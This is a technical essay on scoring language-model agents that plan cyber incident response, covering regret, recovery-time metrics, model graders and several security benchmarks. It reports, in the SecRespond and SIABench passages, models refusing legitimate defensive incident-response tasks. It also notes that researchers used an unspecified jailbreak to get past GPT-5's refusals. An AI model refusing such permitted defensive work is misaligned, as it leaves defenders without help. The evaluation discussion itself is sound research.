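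They also gave more weight to prediction errors close to the best known course of action. This helped when training data was scarce, but models trained only on points very close to it did worse because they couldn't handle small deviations. A recovery model could give extra weight to transitions in the reference plans and to plausible mistakes nearby, such as wiping a server too early. This would require knowing a good plan in advance, which is realistic for training but not during a new attack.

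Accuracy can still matter for planning. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites studies in which extra accuracy brought diminishing returns, but also a theoretical argument that learning from single steps is optimal for an ideal Bayesian learner. Real models have limited capacity, and their small errors compound over long simulations. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch between training a model for accuracy and using it to make decisions is often tolerable for a single fixed task but critical to address when the environment changes. Incident response is closer to a changing environment, since attackers change their methods.

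### How accurate does a forecast need to be?

Grimm and colleagues gave a precise answer in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A model is value equivalent to the real environment if both give the same results in the planner's calculations, for a chosen set of policies and value functions. For recovery time, the model only needs to satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,J(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,J(s')$$

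for the states and actions that matter. Suppose the true next state is (1,1,0,0,0,0) and the model predicts (1,0,1,0,0,0). Exact match is 0. But if each missing entry takes one action, both states are four actions from recovery, and the error doesn't affect the estimate.

Fewer inaccurate models satisfy the definition as it covers more goals and policies. In the example, the model predicts that the evidence is safe when it isn't. If losing evidence matters, the predicted and actual states no longer have the same value. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit of value equivalence as being able to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task, so an organisation first has to decide what the task includes.

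Choosing the best action requires even less than value equivalence. Model A isn't value equivalent, because all its recovery times are too long, but it always picks the best action. The closest experimental parallel with language models is Huang and colleagues' shopping experiment, described earlier, in which one agent's plans improved markedly while exact match hardly changed.

### Scoring the choice

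These results suggest scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to. Let $Q(a)$ be the true expected recovery time after action $a$, and $\hat{a}$ the candidate with the lowest predicted time. The most useful score is regret, the number of steps lost by choosing $\hat{a}$:

$$\text{regret} = Q(\hat{a}) - \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} Q(a),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidates. Best-action agreement is the share of decisions in which regret is zero. Rank correlation compares the whole order. One version, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of actions that the model orders correctly, subtracts the pairs that it orders wrongly, and divides by the number of pairs.

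| Score in the opening example | Model A | Model B | Random choice, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error | 2.0 | 0.17 | – |
| Regret | 0 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| Best action chosen | yes | no | 1 in 3 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Model B's regret is barely better than that of choosing at random. Its rank correlation looks better because it correctly ranks the useless patch last, but that doesn't help when it has chosen the wrong action from the other two. Agreement is also flawed, because it treats a loss of 0.01 steps the same as a loss of five. Regret should therefore be the main score, with the others used to explain it.

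It also helps to measure regret against the best action anyone could take:

$$Q(\hat{a}) - Q(a^*) = \underbrace{Q(\hat{a}) - \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} Q(a)}_{\text{poor choice}} + \underbrace{\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} Q(a) - Q(a^*)}_{\text{poor proposals}}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the best possible action, or in practice the one in a trusted reference plan. Better forecasts can reduce only the first part. If all three proposals are equally useless patches, that part is already zero and the second is large. Hammar and colleagues report a kind of regret that stops growing after about eight rounds of feedback, but it measures how quickly the agent finds a good action with outside help, not how good its unaided forecasts are.

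Measuring $Q$ requires continuing the paired digital-twin runs described earlier until recovery is complete after each candidate action. If recovery times have a standard deviation of two steps, reliably detecting a difference of 0.4 steps would take about 400 runs per action. Larger differences matter more and take far fewer runs to detect. Evaluators should use separate runs to find the best action and to measure its recovery time. Otherwise, the lowest average will underestimate that time, for the reason given above.

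Evaluators could run an easier test without a twin. They would take states from existing incidents, pair the reference action with a useless one, such as the falsely explained patch suggested earlier, and count how often lookahead ranks the useless one higher. This test can't measure small differences between good actions, but it directly checks whether the forecasts filter out useless ones.

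## How is a finished response plan scored?

The papers on language-model planners score a finished plan more simply than regret does, which compares an agent's choice with the best alternative. They call the score recovery time (lower is better), although it mostly counts actions. Hammar and colleagues count one unit for an ordinary action and two for an action with unnecessary steps. The reference plan for the ransomware incident therefore scores 6, and the same plan with one unnecessary scan scores 8. Gao and colleagues count actions the same way, but add a penalty of 20 if a plan doesn't lead to full recovery.

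| Agent | Average recovery time | Fastest frontier model | Largest reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead planner (2025) | 13.46 | 16.21 | 22% |
| Planner that can abstain (February 2026) | 12.02 | 16.21 | 30% |
| Agent with alert forecasts (2026) | 10.3 | – | 23% |

The gains in the last column are "up to" figures. The 2025 planner's 22% is its lead over OpenAI's o3, the slowest frontier model at 17.28. Over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fastest, the 2025 planner leads by 17% and the abstaining planner by 26%. The abstaining planner also received outside feedback on its proposed actions.

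All three papers compare their agents with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which came out between January and April 2025, so the results don't show how the planners compare with current models. Gao and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.2 to grade the plans but didn't compare their agent with it.

Scores from different papers aren't comparable either. If the 23% refers to average recovery times, the slowest frontier model averaged about 13.4 in Gao and colleagues' test. The same three models averaged 16.2 to 17.3 in Hammar and colleagues' test, on incidents from the same four datasets. Differences in grading probably explain much of this gap, so the drop from 13.46 to 10.3 isn't good evidence that the later agent plans better.

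### What should a failure cost?

Suppose agent A recovers nine of ten incidents at a cost of 6 each and fails on the tenth, while agent B recovers all ten at a cost of 8 each. With a failure cost of 20, A's average cost is $(9 \times 6 + 20)/10 = 7.4$, which is better than B's 8.0. With a failure cost of 30, A's average rises to 8.4, which is worse than B's.

In general, an agent with failure rate $f$ and average cost $T$ on the incidents it recovers scores

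$$(1-f)\,T + f\,F,$$

where $F$ is the failure cost. Agents A and B tie at $F = 26$. Whether the true cost is above or below 26 depends on the organisation. If experienced staff are ready to take over, a failed plan may lose only an hour, but a hospital that wrongly believes it has removed the attacker could lose far more.

Hammar and colleagues report failures separately from recovery time, so readers can choose their own penalty for a failure. On the CIC-IDS-2017 incidents, the only dataset where their planner didn't have the shortest recovery time, o3 was slightly faster (12.71 against 12.78) but failed more often (7.86% against 6.11%). If the published times leave out failed recoveries, the planner beats o3 once each failure is counted as a recovery time of more than about 16.5.

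When recovery time is reported separately, an agent that fails on difficult incidents is averaged only over easy ones, which can make it look faster. Comparing two agents' recovery times only on incidents that both recovered would fix this.

The failure cost probably didn't decide the ranking in Gao and colleagues' test, since they report similar failure rates for all methods. But with a fixed cost of 20, a plan can score better by failing than by recovering. For example, a plan of eleven actions that all include unnecessary steps costs 22 if it leads to full recovery. Their wording could also mean that they add the 20 to the cost of the actions taken before the failure. In that case, if agent A took six actions before it failed, its score would rise to 8.0, tying with B.

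Both versions also ignore partial success. A plan that achieves everything except restoring one service costs as much as a plan that achieves nothing.

### A percentage that looks like a count

In the results table of the August 2025 version of Hammar and colleagues' paper, subtracting the percentage of ineffective actions from the recovery time strangely gives almost the same number each time.

| Method | Recovery time | "% ineffective actions" | Difference |
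|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead planner | 13.46 | 8.40 | 5.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 11.12 | 5.09 |
| o3 | 17.28 | 12.26 | 5.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 11.99 | 5.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, CSLE-IDS-2024 only | 21.42 | 16.30 | 5.12 |
| Planner without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 20.48 | 5.20 |

The difference is between 4.95 and 5.18 in all 20 rows of the main results, and between 4.56 and 5.45 in the 15 rows for versions of the planner with a part removed. A true percentage has no reason to rise by one point whenever recovery takes one unit longer.

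The pattern would make sense if the second column were a count rather than a percentage. Gao and colleagues mention that the recoveries in their test data typically take five actions, so each recovery time could be about five units of useful work plus the number in the second column. This is an inference, and the match isn't perfect. The two columns have different standard deviations (1.09 and 0.75 for the planner), which suggests that something else varied too. The final conference version shows the same averages in a bar chart, still labelled as percentages.

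If the column is a count rather than a percentage, far more than 8.4% of the planner's actions are useless. If each useless action counts as one unit, there are 8.4 of them, or about 62% of all its actions. If each counts as two units, there are 4.2, or about 45%. *STAIR* found verified progress in only 26% of this planner's actions, which fits these figures better than 8.4%, although the planner worked under a handicap in that test. The methods rank in the same order on either reading, but the difference would matter to security staff who have to check every proposed action, because the useless share could be one in twelve or about half.

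The failure rates are also puzzling. Hammar and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.44% on CSLE-IDS-2024 over five evaluations. If each evaluation covered all 25 incidents and five false alarms once, there would be 150 runs, and a single failure would already give a rate of 0.67%. Either they ran each incident several times per evaluation, or this column is also mislabelled. The individual plans and grades would settle both questions.

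### What a count of actions leaves out

The count depends on how an agent divides its work into actions. Hammar and colleagues place no limit on what an action may contain, so it can be one command or a whole procedure. The first action in the ransomware plan has two parts, unplugging the server and blocking the outside address. Listing them separately would raise the count by one for the same work, and merging the plan's six actions into three would lower it to 3. Hammar and colleagues call 6 the shortest possible recovery time for this incident, but the scoring rule doesn't enforce that minimum.

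Duration is also missing from the score. In an example from the same paper, a response takes 151 minutes:

| Action | Minutes | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and contain the attack | 1 | 1 |
| Preserve evidence | 120 | 1 |
| Evict the attacker and harden the system | 25 | 1 |
| Restore services | 5 | 1 |

Copying disks takes almost 80% of the time but accounts for a quarter of the score. A plan that used two extra actions to cut the copying to 20 minutes would score worse, although it could restore the network more than an hour sooner.

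Adding up minutes would still ignore the order of the actions. If responders copy the disks before they contain the attack, the total remains 151 minutes, but the attacker has two more hours to spread. One can include this by giving each recovery state $s$ a loss per minute, $\ell(s)$, and computing

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \ell(s_t)\, c(s_t, a_t),$$

where $c$ is the duration of the action. Suppose the organisation loses 10 units per minute until the attack is contained and 1 unit per minute from then until full recovery. Containing the attack first leads to a loss of $10 \times 1 + 150 = 160$. Copying the disks first leads to a loss of $10 \times 121 + 30 = 1{,}240$.

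The published rule penalises harmful actions too lightly. An agent that shuts down a healthy payment server receives a penalty of at most two units, the same as for a redundant scan. The penalty grows only if the agent uses another action to switch the server back on. *STAIR* avoids this by reporting damage to legitimate services separately. The problem is especially clear for the five false alarms in Hammar and colleagues' test set, where the best response may be to confirm that nothing is wrong and leave the network alone. They don't explain what recovery time means for a false alarm.

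They argue that execution times vary between systems, and that the count measures how efficient an agent's decisions are without assuming anything about those times. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare how directly two agents reach the goal. They also argue that recovery time is widely used in practice, but one of the sources they cite, an IBM report, measures it in days. A manager who reads "22% shorter recovery times" will probably assume that this figure also refers to time in days.

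Their mathematical model allows a duration for each action and extra penalties for lost service, so the experiments could use both. Gao and colleagues name more realistic action times as future work, and their August 2026 study measures execution time in seconds in a digital twin. For written plans, rough estimates from experienced responders would be enough to distinguish a one-minute containment from a two-hour disk copy, even if they were off by a factor of two.

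### Time spent planning

None of these scores includes the agent's planning time. Gao and colleagues' agent took about 20 minutes to plan a five-action response, or four minutes per action on average. The first action probably takes longer, because the agent simulates the whole recovery before choosing it. If every model call takes equally long and simulated recoveries have the expected length, the first of five decisions uses 81 of 225 calls, or about seven minutes. That decision is usually how to contain the attack, which is when delay does the most damage.

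At the same speed, the four-action response in the table would need about 13 minutes of planning, nearly six of them before containment. This planning lengthens the response by only 8%, but at the loss rates above, it raises the total loss from 160 to about 223, or by 40%. A method without lookahead might need only a few seconds per decision, and the published comparison does not account for this advantage.

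More hardware would reduce planning time. Hammar and colleagues found that it hardly grows with the number of candidate actions if several graphics processors evaluate them in parallel. With all nine simulations running at once, the first decision in the four-action example would take seven calls in a row, or about 40 seconds. An agent could also carry out a prepared containment step immediately and plan the rest while the disks are copying. Evaluators would reward either improvement only if they started timing when the incident reached the agent.

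### Language models as graders

Recovery time also depends on who decides which steps are unnecessary. Hammar and colleagues compare the generated actions with their handwritten reference plans but don't describe the grading procedure. Gao and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to make this decision, and their agent also uses it to revise its guess about the attacker's tactics. If GPT-5.2 misidentifies an attack, the same error may lead the agent to choose the wrong response and GPT-5.2 to accept it when grading.

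The effect is probably limited, because GPT-5.2 suggests only tactics and doesn't write the actions, and it can see the reference plan when it grades. A bias toward OpenAI models could even help o3, one of the agent's competitors. But the frontier models get no advice from the grader, so they and the agent aren't compared on equal terms. A simple check would be to have another developer's model grade the same plans.

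A plan's writing style may also bias its grade. Fine-tuning made the small model much better at matching the reference actions in its training dataset. A grader given a similar reference may favour familiar wording and mark an equally good but unfamiliar action as unnecessary. Evaluators could rewrite all plans in one neutral style before grading them.

In Gao and colleagues' August 2026 study, Codex, a coding agent that runs on a GPT model, passed 128 of 150 actions (85%). It could see the reference actions. The pass rate ranged from 23 of 30 for one group of tactics to 28 of 30 for two others, a difference that could be due to chance.

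The true share of good actions depends on how often Codex is wrong. If it passes a share $g$ of good actions and a share $b$ of bad ones, then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{pass rate} - b}{g - b}.$$

If Codex passed every good action and 40% of the bad ones, the true share of good actions would be $(0.853 - 0.4)/0.6 \approx 76\%$. Gao and colleagues don't report the pass rate for good actions ($g$) or for bad ones ($b$).

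### How well do these graders agree with experts?

The best evidence on using models as graders in incident response comes from *SecRespond*, which averages scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A security expert graded ten agent runs on each of 60 randomly chosen checkpoints (individual items in the grading scheme) without seeing the models' scores. The expert's scores and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by 0.15 points on average. The models were slightly stricter than the expert, and none noticeably favoured models from its own developer.

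This is encouraging, but it doesn't validate GPT-5.2 or Codex as graders of response plans. Grading a checkpoint against a detailed rubric takes less judgement than deciding whether a step was necessary. The average of three models is also likely to be more reliable than one model. And because the study used only one expert, we can't tell from it how much experts disagree.

Outside security, agreement varies between models. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested four language-model judges on humanitarian situation reports, using 100 items that the researchers had labelled themselves. All four judges agreed with at least 70% of the labels, but only a Gemini model also reached 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

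$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. One of the judges agreed on 79% of the items but had a kappa of only 0.59.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when most answers pass. If an expert and a model each pass 85% of actions, about the rate in the Codex test, they would agree 74.5% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.41.

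Experts often disagree about open-ended work. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Random choice would give 50%. The sample is small, with a 95% interval of 54% to 80% for the judge, but the disagreement between experts shows why a study of response plans needs several of them. If experts agree with each other on only 60% of disputed steps, a model that agrees with an individual expert on 60% is doing as well as can be expected.

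*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports less favourable results. One study it covers identified twelve types of bias in model judges. Another found them more lenient than human judges and biased towards systems that use language models. The second study was about general question answering, and *SecRespond*'s stricter rubric may explain why its judges weren't lenient. Leniency here could hide the useless actions that lookahead is supposed to remove, though it would be harmless if it raised all scores equally.

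### Good plans that differ from the reference

An incident usually has more than one correct response. In the ransomware case, the reference plan copies the infected server's hard drive and then wipes it. Responders could instead remove the drive, lock it away as evidence and install a new one. This preserves the evidence and removes the malware from that server in one action, without hours of copying. A grader that looks for a disk copy would wrongly mark the evidence as lost. Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can have the same effect. In their example of a recovery, responders can either upgrade the vulnerable software or patch it while it runs.

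The order can vary too, since the six stages of recovery can come in 720 orders. If restoration must come last and the evidence must be safe before anyone removes the attacker, 60 orders remain. Requiring containment first leaves 12, and the reference plan uses only one of them. Graders should therefore check the few rules that matter, such as not wiping a drive before its contents are safe, and accept any order that follows them.

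The pass rule in the August study is a step in this direction because it judges an action by how far it advances the recovery, not by how closely its text matches. But judging one action at a time can still be unfair. If an agent evicts the attacker at the point where the reference plan preserves evidence, both actions complete one entry, yet the eviction may have destroyed the evidence. Conversely, a careful agent may take an extra action to check that the backup is clean, which looks unnecessary but matters if the backup contains the ransomware.

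Grading the whole plan by its effects would be fairer. For each of the six entries, the grader would name the action that makes it true and any action that undoes it or harms a working service. Only actions that do none of these could receive the penalty, and reasonable safety checks should be exempt. Several experts could also write reference plans independently, without seeing the ideal order from the agent's prompt. If only one expert includes a step, the grader shouldn't call it unnecessary without a specific reason.

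To test a grader, evaluators could give it plans whose quality they already know. Half would be valid plans that look unlike the reference, such as the one with the removed drive. The other half would resemble the reference but contain a serious mistake, such as wiping the drive one step too early. The pass rates for the two halves estimate $g$ and $b$ for the cases where graders are most likely to go wrong. With 50 plans of each kind, the margin of error would be at most about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a grader that mainly rewards resemblance. If the grader and the experts still disagree about a plan, evaluators can run it in a digital twin to see whether its commands work. The organisation has to decide before the test whether an extra backup check is worth ten minutes, because the digital twin can't show that.

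## What would show that such a benchmark can be trusted?

Anyone who relies on a benchmark score assumes that repeating the test would give about the same result, that the score measures the intended ability, and that agents with good scores also respond well to real incidents. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Counting the words in a response plan gives the same result every time, but it doesn't measure the plan's quality. An exam could measure knowledge of forensics well without predicting which agent will take down a working payment server during a recovery.

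### Would other incidents give the same score?

Hammar and colleagues repeated their evaluation with five random seeds. Error bars over seeds show how much the result changes when the same agent faces the same incidents again, but not how much it would change with other incidents. If an agent recovers from the same 20 of 25 incidents with every seed, its recovery rate is always 80% and the error bar is zero. But the 95% confidence interval for its recovery rate on new incidents of the same kind runs from 61% to 91%.

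More runs can't make up for a lack of incidents. If recovery time has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ between incidents and $\sigma_w$ between runs of one incident, the standard error of the average over $n$ incidents with $r$ runs each is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nr}}.$$

With invented values of 5 for $\sigma_b$ and 3 for $\sigma_w$, 25 incidents with five runs each give a standard error of 1.04. Increasing the runs to 100 per incident lowers it only to 1.00, while using 50 incidents with five runs each lowers it to 0.73.

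Detecting rare failures takes even more incidents. An agent with a failure rate of $f$ gets through 25 incidents without a failure with probability $(1-f)^{25}$, which is 5% when $f$ is about 11%. A perfect record on 25 incidents is therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in nine. Ruling out failure rates above 1% at the same 5% level would take about 300 incidents without a failure.

Resampling by incident gives an interval for almost any score. The evaluator draws 25 incidents at random from the 25 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator computes the score for that draw, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. All runs of an incident stay together in each draw. Variants of one attack should also stay together, since an agent that fails on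 one will probably fail on the others.

To compare two agents, the evaluator should first subtract their scores on each incident, then resample the differences. This removes the variation caused by some incidents being hard for both agents.

### Ten compromised hosts

*SecRespond* (July 2026), the benchmark built on frozen disks, shows how much these choices matter. Researchers from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology attacked ten hosts over a network, then copied their disks. They chose the attacks to resemble those on 372 real compromised cloud hosts. The ten hosts cover four kinds of entry point, 21 ATT&CK techniques and five operating systems.

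On one host, the attacker guesses the root password, installs a cryptocurrency miner, adds three ways to restart it, and clears the login log. The agent receives five alerts and has to find the rest of the attack by searching the disk. Across the benchmark, only 30–40% of the attacker's actions can trigger an alert.

Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for grading the agents' reports and repair plans, between 20 and 45 per host according to the *SecRespond* dataset page. A checkpoint can give up to three points for detection (finding the problem, citing evidence and identifying the cause) and up to two for the plan (a correct fix and a complete one). The detection score drops to zero if the agent invents a file or a vulnerability, and the plan score drops to zero if it gives dangerous advice without a warning.

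Any two of the three language-model judges give the same score 72–75% of the time. The table shows six of the 23 models tested, ordered by plan score.

| Model | Detection | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine hosts) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% |

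All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning. The published best result, 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, is the average of its two scores, although the dataset page includes an instruction not to combine them.

That result also leaves out a host. Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at an incident with a self-spreading worm, and the researchers averaged its scores over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero would lower the average to 65.1% and move the model from first place to seventh (a calculation from the published scores, not in the paper). Leaving it out makes sense for measuring what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. But a refusal would not help an organisation with a worm on its server, so a benchmark for choosing an agent should count refusals as failures.

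Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 is uncertain even on the nine shared hosts. Opus 4.7 scores 4.6 points higher on average, leading on six hosts and trailing on three, but the 95% interval for the paired difference is −1.5 to 10.7. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would widen the interval to −3.9 to 13.1. With the same spread of differences, detecting a true lead of this size 80% of the time would take about 25 hosts.

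The 280 checkpoints don't solve this problem, because those on the same host depend on the same attack and often on the same discovery. If the correlation between checkpoints on a host were only 0.1, the 280 would provide about as much information as 76 independent ones. The ten hosts still support broader conclusions, such as that every model shows a gap between detection and planning.

### What do the plan scores measure?

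The researchers conclude from the gap that agents find problems but don't finish repairing them. For instance, a plan may remove the malicious program but leave a stolen password in use. The gap could also arise because the point for completeness requires verification steps and attention to side effects, while the printed prompt for Linux hosts asks only for a structured, prioritised plan. An agent that proposed the right fix at every checkpoint but never explained how to check it would score 50%.

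An experiment in the same paper suggests that unstated expectations account for part of the gap. The researchers gave some models a written routine from a commercial incident-response product, with templates for the reports and the plan but no answers for any host. GPT-5.4's plan score on the password-guessing host rose from 26% to 83%. The model could evidently write a much better plan once it knew what one should contain. But the routine also taught it how experts investigate, and an agent that checks its repairs only when told to has a real weakness. Adding a sentence to the original prompt that asks for verification steps would help separate the two explanations.

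The judge models' close agreement with a human expert, described earlier, shows that they apply the rubric much as a person would. Because the expert used the same rubric, the agreement doesn't show that the rubric rewards the right things. To test that, a second group of experts could write checkpoints for the same hosts without seeing the first set. If the ranking of the tested models changed a lot, the scores would depend too heavily on who wrote the checkpoints.

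The published plan scores also come from judges who only read the plan, so a plan with a wrong file path could earn full marks. Yet the prompt for Windows hosts includes a warning that another agent will run every command unattended on a production server.

*SecRespond* doesn't require forecasts either, so a high score is no evidence that an agent can predict the effect of an action. It tests the earlier step of working out what state the network is in. The models averaged 75.4% for detecting malicious files, processes and connections, but only 58.8% for detecting the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access after a reboot. Most missed a hidden startup command on the password-guessing host.

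An agent that misses such a mechanism may record the attacker as evicted even though the malware will return at the next login. The published state-forecast scores can't reveal this mistake because the test supplies the correct previous state. A model could score an exact match of 0.98 on that test and still begin most real forecasts from the wrong state. Evaluators should therefore score forecasts twice, once from the correct state and once from the state the agent has inferred. The difference would show how much accuracy the agent loses when it has to infer the state itself.

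The benchmark includes a useful baseline, which the alert forecasts lack. A commercial scanner that matches files against known patterns scored 43.6% on detecting malicious files, processes and connections, and 2.1% on detecting the mechanisms that survive a reboot. The agents scored 58.8% on those mechanisms, which is incomplete but far better than the scanner.

### How other benchmarks get their answers

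Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a benchmark called SIABench from 25 exercises on platforms that train security analysts. They took the answers from public write-ups and checked them by hand against the evidence files. They also rewrote leading questions. For example, they first ask whether there is any evidence of a port scan, instead of asking which address carried it out.

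Fourteen security professionals and researchers then rated a sample of the rewritten questions and ATT&CK labels, with averages between 3.2 and 3.5 on a four-point scale. These ratings support the wording and the labels, but they are weak evidence that the answers are right, because the raters didn't solve the incidents independently.

The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions per incident but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and got every question right in five. For incident response, the number of fully solved incidents may matter more than the average, since one missed backdoor can undo the rest of the work.

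Claude's lead of eight completed incidents to five is weak evidence that it is the better model. The results by category imply that GPT-5 completed at least two incidents that Claude didn't, so Claude completed at least five that GPT-5 didn't. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as five to two about 45% of the time.

Jajodia and colleagues also tested models on exercises published after their training data ended. GPT-4o answered 37% of the questions in one set of seven exercises and 75% in another of four. The sets were small and differed in difficulty, so either one alone would have given a misleading picture of the model. They ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each incident. The results varied even at a temperature of zero with a fixed seed, because one wrong command could change the rest of an investigation.

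They handled refusals differently from *SecRespond*. GPT-5 treated some of the defensive questions as policy violations, so they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. Their score shows what GPT-5 can do, but an organisation that used it without a jailbreak might get worse results.

Researchers can also get reliable reference answers by running the attacks themselves. For *CFA-Bench*, De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 attacks on 13 kinds of service and labelled each one by hand. An agent must determine which service the attacker targeted, whether it was vulnerable, which known flaw the attacker used, and whether the attack succeeded. A program grades the agent's answers by matching text patterns, which avoids the biases of a language-model judge but may reject a correct answer in unexpected wording.

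The published scores for the last question look wrong. Fifteen of the 20 attacks succeeded, so always answering "yes" would score 75%, but the three agents scored 13.3%, 23.5% and 17.3%. These scores are almost identical to the agents' average step counts lower in the same table, which are 13.3, 23.3 and 17.3. With 20 incidents and three runs each, scores of 23.5% and 17.3% aren't possible. A copying error seems more likely than agents doing far worse than a coin toss, and a simple baseline in the table would have made such an error easy to spot.

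Two other benchmarks test narrower skills. According to *SecRespond*, ExCyTIn-Bench has agents investigate threats using alerts and security logs, but gives them no compromised disk to search. CyberSOCEval covers malware analysis and threat reports, and Jajodia and colleagues note that its questions on the reports are multiple choice. This format makes grading exact, but an agent may recognise the right answer in a list without being able to find it in a log.

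All of these benchmarks test whether an agent understands what has already happened. Their answers are easier to check than forecasts because the evidence is fixed. But the scores can't show whether the agent would choose the right next action, or whether that action would work.

### Scoring forecasts, decisions and outcomes together

A test of all three claims would follow the same incidents from forecast to recovery. One possible design has four steps, with sample sizes chosen to balance precision against machine time.

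1. Build 40 incidents on an emulated network, covering at least ten kinds of attack, with simulated users and an attacker who reacts to the defence. A few should be false alarms. The attacks should be newer than the models' training data.
2. Pause each incident before containment and again before a disk wipe, as suggested earlier. At each pause, every agent gets the same four possible actions, including waiting and a useless one. For each action, it predicts the next alerts, the next recovery state and the time to full recovery. It then chooses one.
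3. Run each action five times, always followed by the same scripted response. Comparing the results with the predictions gives the forecast scores, and comparing the chosen action with the best of the four gives the regret.
4. Let each agent handle the whole incident by itself, three times, in a fresh copy of the network. Record whether it recovered, how long it took from the moment the agent received the incident, and whether legitimate services suffered. A refusal counts as a failure.

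Giving every agent the same four actions saves a lot of work because the same set of runs can be used to score all the agents. Step 3 takes 1,600 runs, and step 4 takes 960 with eight agents. The total of 2,560 is about 19 times the number of episodes in Nyberg and colleagues' experiment. A pilot with ten incidents and three agents would need 490 runs, which is enough to find faults in the testbed but not to rank the agents.

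The test also needs simple baselines at each stage: a no-change forecast of the state, a random choice among the four actions, and a defender that does nothing. An agent that forecasts well but recovers no more networks than the defender that does nothing would fail the test.

The fixed choices don't show whether an agent would have thought of a good action itself. Step 4 covers this by requiring the agent to propose its own actions, which evaluators can then compare with the expert list.

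### How strong would the correlation have to be?

The obvious test is whether agents with better forecasts have lower regret and recover more often. But with eight agents, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.94. Testing 23 models, as in *SecRespond*, would narrow the interval considerably, and a correlation of 0.8 would have one from 0.58 to 0.91.

Even a high correlation between two scores wouldn't make one a substitute for the other. The published detection and plan scores have a correlation of 0.80 across the 23 models, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored almost three points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on detection and more than 20 points lower on planning.

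Looking at individual incidents provides more data but introduces another problem. A difficult incident lowers every agent's forecast score and recovery rate, so the two would be correlated even if forecasts had no effect on the response. One can remove this effect by adjusting each score $x_{ai}$ of agent $a$ on incident $i$:

$$\tilde{x}_{ai} = x_{ai} - \bar{x}_a - \bar{x}_i + \bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the agent's average, $\bar{x}_i$ the incident's average over all agents, and $\bar{x}$ the overall average. If an agent forecasts unusually well on an incident, given how good the agent is and how hard the incident is, the adjusted score is positive. The question is whether its adjusted recovery rate tends to be positive too. Resampling whole incidents gives the interval for this correlation.

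Evaluators should calculate the correlation between forecasts and decisions separately from the correlation between decisions and outcomes, because a weak correlation has a different explanation in each case.

| Better forecasts go with lower regret | Lower regret goes with better outcomes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The forecast score is a useful, cheaper guide to performance on similar incidents |
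| No | Yes | The forecast score counts errors that don't affect the choice, or misses those that do |
| Yes | No | The agent chooses well from a list but proposes poor actions or writes commands that fail |
| No | No | The test may be too small or noisy, or the scores may measure the wrong things |

Even two strong correlations wouldn't prove that better forecasts cause better responses, because a more capable model may be better at both forecasting and writing commands. Adding errors to one agent's forecasts, as suggested earlier, would test for a causal effect. If the errors hardly worsen recovery, improving the forecasts is probably not worth much effort.

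None of the planner papers or benchmarks discussed so far reports all three scores for the same incidents. Gao and colleagues' August 2026 digital-twin study comes closest. It reports the accuracy of the agent's beliefs about the servers and the recovery rates for three scenarios, but not regret, and three scenarios are too few for a useful correlation. Recovery was also about 90% in all three, although the cross-entropy of the beliefs was more than three times as high in the worst scenario as in the best.

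An emulated network also can't fully support the third claim, because it leaves out much of what happens in an organisation under attack. A cautious next step would be to run the agent alongside human responders without letting it act. Before each action the staff take, the agent would record a forecast, and evaluators would compare it with what happened. This would test forecasts on a live network at little risk, but only for actions the staff chose. Collecting enough incidents would also take a long time, unless several organisations shared their results.
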